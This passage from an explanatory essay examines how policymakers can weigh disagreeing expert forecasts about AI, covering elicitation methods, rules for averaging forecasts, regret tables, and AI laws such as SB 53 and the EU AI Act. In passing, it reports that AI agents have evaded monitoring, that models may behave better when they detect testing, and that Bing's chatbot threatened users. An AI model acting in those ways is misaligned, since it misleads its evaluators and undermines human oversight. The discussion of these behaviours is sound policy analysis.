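| Little evidence | AI will outperform people at most mental work by 2100 | AI will cause human extinction by 2100 |

The bottom left corner is most likely to mislead a minister. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate gave the forecast there almost the same high probability. But nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and both groups may have relied on the same trends. Someone who heard only that experts agree could mistake this forecast for a finding as secure as the one above it.

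### What a consensus text can hide

Ressa told reporters that when 40 scientists have to agree, "You build toward the center." The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, a government that reads the report as the panel's best estimate will underestimate how worried some members are. Members who think the dangers are exaggerated may have compromised too, and readers couldn't tell that from the text either.

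A consensus estimate can leave out risks that experts don't understand well enough to quantify, as happened with climate change. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica in future, because the IPCC thought scientists did not understand this well enough to quantify it. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers remembered only the range. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that the search for consensus had drawn attention away from the outcomes coastal planners most needed to know about.

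There are good reasons to seek consensus. Ressa thinks a report that recommends no policy is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, and governments may find it harder to dismiss a text that scientists from 37 countries have accepted. Publishing every objection could make a fringe view look as if half the field held it. Courts issue one ruling and let judges who disagree publish their reasons. A scientific panel could do the same, and state how many members share each dissent.

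### Asking experts for probabilities

Officials can avoid some of these problems by asking experts for probabilities instead of an agreed text. *Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for collecting, and sometimes combining, these judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a large panel of this kind.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate, and the experts give their first answers before they can influence one another. Later answers usually move closer together. That may be because people have learned something or because they dislike disagreeing with the group,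 so the organiser should publish the first answers as well as the final ones.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give some experts more weight than others. Volcanologists have used it to advise the authorities on Montserrat during eruptions. The analyst first asks the experts test questions about quantities whose true values the analyst knows and they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, which they judge the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

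Out of 20 true values, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1 below the low figure, 9 between the low and middle figures, 9 between the middle and high figures, and 1 above the high figure. Suppose an overconfident expert has 5 in each group, so that half the true values fall outside a range that should contain 90% of them. Cooke measures the mismatch as

*I* = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*),

where *s* is the share of true values that fell in each group and *p* is the share that should have. Here *I* is about 0.51. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives 20.4. A standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) converts this into the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do so badly by luck, which is about 0.0001. That is the expert's calibration score. A perfect match scores 1.

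An expert can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a measure of *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower ranges. If two experts both score 0.5 for calibration and one is twice as informative, the more informative expert gets two-thirds of the weight, the other gets a third, and the overconfident expert gets almost none, regardless of reputation.

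For AI, an analyst could write good test questions about benchmark scores, prices or companies' revenue, and use the resulting weights for forecasts of the next year or two. Test questions that resemble questions about human extinction are much harder to write. An expert who knows exactly how fast scores rise may have no special insight into whether AI systems would turn against people, and a forecast that used Cooke's weights would look precise without showing this limitation.

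Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, warned against averaging the answers of experts who hold different models of how the world works. In 1995, he and David Keith published interviews with 16 climate scientists about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most gave broadly similar, wide ranges, but one was very sure there would be very little warming. Averaging their answers would have hidden this scientific disagreement and produced a slightly lower estimate that nobody had proposed. Morgan advised analysts to work through the policy question separately using each expert's view, to see whether the differences change the answer.

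### When the averaging rule makes the decision

Suppose a government asks 20 experts for the chance that releasing a certain model will lead to a disaster that a delay would prevent. Ten say 1% and ten say 25%. The government has weighed the harm of such a disaster against the drawbacks of waiting and decided to require a delay if the chance is above 10%.

The ordinary average is (1% + 25%)/2, or 13%, so the government requires a delay.

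Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives the geometric mean that Rosenberg and colleagues used. A chance of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the result is

√(1/99 × 1/3) = √(1/297) ≈ 1/17.2.

Odds of 1 to 17.2 are a probability of about 5.5%, so the government allows the release. Neither the experts nor the government have changed their minds, so whoever chose the averaging rule, perhaps a junior analyst, has decided the policy.

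A median wouldn't help when experts split into two camps. If ten experts estimated 1% and ten estimated 25%, any value from 1% to 25% would be a median, and analysts would by convention use the midpoint, 13%. Adding one more expert would move the median to 1% or 25%, depending on which camp that expert agreed with.

The ordinary average makes sense if one camp's figure is correct and the government has no idea which, because a 50% chance of 1% and a 50% chance of 25% come to 13%. Averaging log-odds has a different advantage, which is that the result is the same whether the experts see new evidence before or after the analyst combines their views. If a test result doubles everyone's odds, the camps move to about 2% and 40%, and their pooled figure is 10.4%, exactly what the analyst would get by doubling the old pooled odds. The ordinary average of 2% and 40% is 21%, whereas doubling the odds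 of the old average gives 23%. In this example, the choice of rule would no longer affect the decision after the test result, since both rules now favor a delay.

The government learns most from seeing that half of the experts say about 1% and half say about 25%. It can then see that their disagreement matters only for thresholds between those figures, and it can ask why there are two camps. If all 20 experts had said 13%, the average would be the same, but there would be no rival model to test.

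### Science courts and honest brokers

Officials can also have experts question each other in public. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the *science court*, for disputes in which policy depends on contested science. An advocate for each side would present evidence and cross-examine the other advocate. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the outcome. They would publish a ruling on the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians.

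Cross-examination is good at exposing faulty tests. An opponent would quickly have asked Apple's researchers whether all their river puzzles had solutions. Cross-examination would also give officials more of the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list, because they could see which objections went unanswered.

But advocates in a science court try to win, and a persuasive one can mislead judges as well as ministers. The judges would also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which, as Rudner argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. And both sides have to agree on which questions are factual. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the parties could not agree on its terms and it never sat.

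The adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues organised produced a list of questions with answers due by 2030, though it did not rule on which side was right. A court that had to pick a winner might never have produced such a list.

The political scientist Roger Pielke thinks experts should be clearer about which role they are playing. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes four. A *pure scientist* publishes research without considering its use. A *science arbiter* answers officials' factual questions. An *issue advocate* argues for a particular policy. An *honest broker* sets out the available policies, including ones the expert dislikes, and explains what each would probably do. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to people who claim to be reporting only the science while steering officials towards one policy.

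Both AI assessments aim to inform policy without prescribing it, but the UN panel sometimes prescribes it anyway. It writes that AI agents are "a step change that demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. These recommendations may be good, but a reader can't tell whether all 40 members share the values behind them. An honest broker would have described several options for making companies more careful, including leaving the law alone, and the likely results of each.

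### What a useful briefing contains

A briefing should first state the claim exactly. For example, the UN panel reports a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Denmark. It concludes that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite research from both countries that found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, and other studies that found a decline among early-career workers. So the panel's contrast may come from comparing young workers with all workers rather than from differences between the two countries.

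The panel also reports a median forecast of 1.2% a year for American productivity by 2030. The main text describes this as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but the footnote describes it as total growth. Productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI, so these are very different forecasts.

The briefing should then give the range of views and how many experts hold each. It should separate what experts expect to happen from what they think would happen under certain conditions. For example, the UN panel's economic figures range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. An economist could accept both, because the first is a forecast and the second assumes that AI has automated everything.

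The next step is to find out why experts disagree and which questions their disagreement depends on. At the UN briefing, Bengio said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI is going. A footnote in the panel's own report cites a large survey that found nearly the opposite. Most of the disagreement remained when experts assumed the same AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb it. A finance ministry that accepts Bengio's explanation should pay for better tests of AI, while one that accepts the survey's should study how firms hire. To find out which explanation is right, officials could ask each economist for two forecasts, one assuming slow AI progress and one assuming rapid progress, and see how much the economists still disagree under each assumption.

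Finally, the briefing should record what evidence each expert has seen. One may have worked with a company's unreleased models, another may have read METR's findings before Anthropic redacted them, and a third may have read only the public version. Economists studying jobs can use payroll records, but AI companies hold most of the information about what people use their models for. The UN panel wants official statisticians to get access to more of it.

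The date of an expert's evidence matters for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and the UN panel's figures run to May 2026. The panel gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI. Anthropic's November launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 gives 74.2% with tools. An expert who last checked in the spring may disagree with one who checked last week only because they have seen different models.

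## How should policymakers decide while experts still disagree?

A minister may learn from a good briefing where experts disagree and why, but still have to act before any of them change their minds. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma* in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

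The harm from restricting AI too much is harder to see than the harm from restricting it too little. If a government slows AI down and a cancer drug arrives three years late as a result, nobody can name the patients who would have lived. If it does nothing and someone uses a model to start an epidemic, everybody will see the harm, but too late to prevent it. Repealing a bad rule is easier than stopping an epidemic, though companies and officials who have built their work around the rule may defend it.

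### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that Dean Ball had opposed as speculative. Newsom wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar statements from members of Congress, investors and academics. In one, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. A ban is highly committal because it costs a lot and is hard to reverse, and a government that acts on weak evidence may ban the wrong thing.

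Bommasani's group developed the argument in 2025. They want governments to help produce evidence as well as use it, by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm afterwards, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also concede that industries have used calls for evidence as an excuse for doing nothing, as tobacco companies did by pointing to inconclusive studies for years.

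Casper and colleagues think this danger is greater than the evidence-based camp admits, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a row 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

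Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

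Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues call the risk of making some companies do unnecessary paperwork practically negligible next to the risks from AI. That seems to understate the drawbacks, because paperwork can also reassure a regulator who lacks the staff to read it. But their main point follows from the rule for the four advisers, under which a measure is worth taking if it reduces the chance of harm by more than *C*/*L*, so when *C* is small, a small reduction is enough.

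The two camps therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want testing and disclosure now, and neither thinks a government should do nothing until it has proof. They still disagree about how much evidence would justify stopping a company from building or releasing a model.

### Ways to decide without agreement

Senator Bernie Sanders would stop AI companies now. When he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, he said that anyone speeding towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). This is *precaution*, which means acting against a grave danger before anyone has proved that it is real. Precaution makes most sense if the danger is irreversible and stopping is fairly safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that stopping is rarely safe,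 since nearly every policy creates risks of its own. A halt could, for example, delay the cures that Amodei expects. President Trump objects that America is racing China and "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should not depart from existing law until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. Waiting does little damage if the first serious harm is small and regulators can learn from it what to fix. Roman Yampolskiy's reply to LeCun also applies here, because regulators can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone.

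Governments can also prepare for harm without predicting where it will come from. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *resilience* in *AI as Normal Technology*, and they prefer policies that help, or at least do no damage, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Fixing flaws in hospital software is useful whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not AI helped design them. These measures cost money and require work from many organisations outside the AI industry. They also assume that society will have time to recover from each incident. People who expect an intelligence explosion doubt this, and better hospital software would do little to contain a superintelligence that people had lost control of.

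Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision-making* for cases where people can't agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the policy and run it again. In one test, a Southern California water agency's plan did badly mainly in futures where rainfall dropped, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without first settling how likely it was.

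Hydrologists had a decent model of the water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects society. The method also takes time. People who prefer to weigh outcomes by their probability object that it can lead a government to spend heavily on preparing for a very unlikely future.

Policymakers can also fund tests to gather evidence. Senate bill 2938, from 2025, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. According to the bill summary on Congress Docket, the tests would include attempts to break a model's safeguards, and developers who violated the law would pay at least $1 million a day. The data would be used to develop later standards and rules, according to the text on congress.wiki. This approach will help only if good tests exist or soon will, and if the results come in time to be useful. Someone who wants a halt to AI development will object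 that companies keep building during the testing.

An *if-then commitment* is a promise by a developer or government that if a test finds a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place before work continues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. A sceptic and a worried expert can both support such a commitment, because the sceptic expects the ability never to appear and the worried expert expects it soon. But someone has to keep testing and prepare safeguards that may never be needed, and the test has to find the ability before it does damage. Casar objects to leaving such promises to companies. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call).

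### A policy for people who disagree

A made-up example shows how people with very different forecasts can support the same policy. Suppose AI progress will be either slow or dangerously fast, and a government can do nothing, halt AI development, or monitor it and impose stricter rules if set triggers are met. The losses include both the harm from AI and the burden of the policy, measured in the same unit.

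| Policy | Cost if progress is fast | Cost if progress is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Halt | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 25 | 5 | 15 |

*Regret* is how much worse a policy turns out than the policy that would have been best given how fast AI progresses. If progress is fast, the best policy is a halt, at 10, so doing nothing has a regret of 90 and monitoring has a regret of 15. If progress is slow, the best policy is no action, at 0, so a halt has a regret of 40 and monitoring has a regret of 5. Monitoring has the smallest worst-case regret, and a government can work that out without estimating how likely fast progress is.

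A government that does have a probability can compare expected costs. If *p* is the chance of fast progress, they are:

- no action: 100*p*
- halt: 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 30*p*
- monitoring: 25*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 20*p*

Monitoring has a lower expected loss than no action when 5 + 20*p* < 100*p*, which means *p* is above 5/80, or 6.25%. It has a lower expected loss than a halt when 5 + 20*p* < 40 − 30*p*, which means *p* is below 35/50, or 70%. So anyone whose estimate of *p* is between 6.25% and 70% should choose monitoring.

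That range is wide enough to cover some real disagreements. If "fast" means that AI progress triples in speed before 2029, the median superforecaster gives it an 8% chance and the median expert 20%, and both estimates fall within the range. Both forecasters should support monitoring, and so should a much more worried adviser who puts the chance at 60%.

All three advisers should also be willing to pay for evidence. If the adviser at 8% could find out in advance which world was coming, the government would halt in the fast world and do nothing in the slow one, so the expected cost would be 0.08 × 10, or 0.8. That is 5.8 less than the cost of monitoring. The saving is 7 for the adviser at 20% and 11 for the one at 60%. So all three could agree to spend up to 5.8 on a perfect early test, though real tests are worth less because their results are sometimes wrong.

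### When the agreement breaks down

The figure of 25 for monitoring depends on how often the tests catch dangerous progress in time. Suppose monitoring itself costs 5, responding to danger caught in time costs another 15, and the damage from missing it costs 100. The average in the fast world is then 25 only if the tests catch the danger about 94% of the time. If they catch it half the time, the average is 5 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 100, or 62.5.

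| Chance of fast progress | No action | Halt | Monitoring, tests catch 94% | Monitoring, tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 37.6 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 34 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 22 | 17 | 39.5 |

With the weaker tests, the adviser who puts the chance at 8% should prefer no action, the one at 20% should still prefer monitoring, and the one at 60% should prefer a halt. Monitoring now has the lowest expected loss only if the chance is between about 12% and 40%. It also does worse than a halt on maximum regret, because its figure rises to 52.5 while a halt's stays at 40. Experts who had agreed on a policy despite their different forecasts would now have to argue about the forecasts.

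Experts may well disagree about the tests too. Outside testers found several ways for an AI agent to get past monitoring of the kind AI companies use, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. A government that adopts triggers therefore depends on its evaluators not being fooled, so it should have somebody try to fool them.

Differences in values can also break the agreement. The table sets the damage from missed danger at 100, but Dev, the adviser who gave extra weight to irreversible losses, might set it at 10,000. With that figure, even if tests catch 94% of cases, monitoring would have the lowest expected loss only for chances between about 0.05% and 5.5%, and all three advisers would choose a halt. This assumes that a halt works. If other countries carried on, the loss from halting in the fast world could be far more than 10.

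### What sets off a legal duty

Lawmakers have to turn disputed facts into conditions that a court can apply. One common solution is to use conditions that people can measure without agreeing about whether a model is dangerous. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That September he signed a different bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

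SB 53 largely lets large AI developers decide whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it makes that decision, and must then follow it. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework without first proving that the model was dangerous. But a company that expects little danger can comply by writing a lenient framework and following it.

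New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act closer to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

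The European Union's AI Act gives scientists a formal role. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties. A panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model below the threshold belongs in the stricter category. The alert has to give facts and reasons, but the Commission decides what to do. It can act even if scientists disagree, and it doesn't have to act on their warning. The Commission has had power to enforce these rules since August 2026, and Forkast reports that more than 30 AI companies have received formal requests for information.

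The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make disputed capabilities illegal. It would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including a system's capacity to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

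| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the strictest duties | The developer, under its own published framework |
| RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Mainly the developer |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force | 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | The Commission, which scientists can alert |
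| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not law | Any of six traits, or 10²⁵ operations for the pause | A new federal department |

Anyone applying the "could lead to" test would have to make the kind of forecast on which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree. Even the listed traits are open to argument. Reason, which opposes the bill, accepts that people could debate whether METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But it notes that "automate" has no such qualifier, and that the sponsors announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. A court could instead read "automate" to mean doing all the research, which no model does yet.

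The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. The sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Ethan Mollick, who called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, might think it comes close to meeting this definition, while Epoch's staff, who found it fell short of their standard on every task, might disagree. The summary also covers a system that people could "easily" modify to reach that level, so whether someone had committed a crime could depend on a dispute about elicitation.

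Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, answers this by citing Yampolskiy's point that many laws cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right that vague boundaries are common in law, but they do more harm when the penalties are severe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years in some cases.

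### Who has to prove what

When experts disagree, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose the best estimate is that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the developer must show that the model is at least 99% likely to be safe, it stays off the market. If the regulator must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it goes on sale. The two rules give different results for any chance between 1% and 50%, and much of the disagreement about AI falls in that range.

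American law requires a manufacturer to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For most other products, the authorities or an injured customer must show that something is wrong. Anthropic in effect took on the burden of proof itself when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

SB 53 puts the burden of proof on the state, whose attorney general must show that a company broke the law. The EU splits the burden. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is risky, but the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Sanders and Casar bill would put most of the burden on developers, who would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Prosecutors would still have to prove a crime beyond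 reasonable doubt, and an expert witness for the defence could probably raise some doubt about whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. So a researcher who honestly thought a model was harmless might be safer from prosecution than a colleague who wrote a worried memo and kept working. Casper and colleagues describe the same incentive in civil cases, where lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers because an opposing lawyer may find the document. They propose requiring the documentation, so that companies gain nothing by leaving dangers unrecorded.

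Who judges whether a model is dangerous matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. A company knows its model best but has the most to lose from finding a danger. A government department has less to lose but may lack the staff or access to check. Independent evaluators could fill part of this gap. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes federal rules for frontier developers that would define "independent verification organizations," among other bodies. If developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient verifiers would attract the most business, so a regulator should assign the verifiers or at least audit them.

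### When to look again

A threshold set in computing operations goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year. After about three years and four months, a developer can build with 10²⁵ operations what once took 10²⁶. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss a model as capable as the ones it was written to cover. If the most dangerous models also use far more computing power by then, the threshold might catch many harmless ones.

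SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold through a quicker procedure, and a developer can ask it to reconsider a model's classification after six months. Quick changes let the rules keep up with evidence but also give companies a reason to lobby constantly.

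Review clauses can depend on the wrong event. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan). Neither condition depends on whether AI has become safer. A Senate opposed to AI could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and a president who favored AI could end it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. The bill could instead end the pause when developers pass specified tests, and require Congress to vote again by a fixed date if none have passed.

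The bill will very likely lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Congress could also override state laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how Republicans tried to add a provision to do this to a defence bill in November 2025. The final bill left it out.
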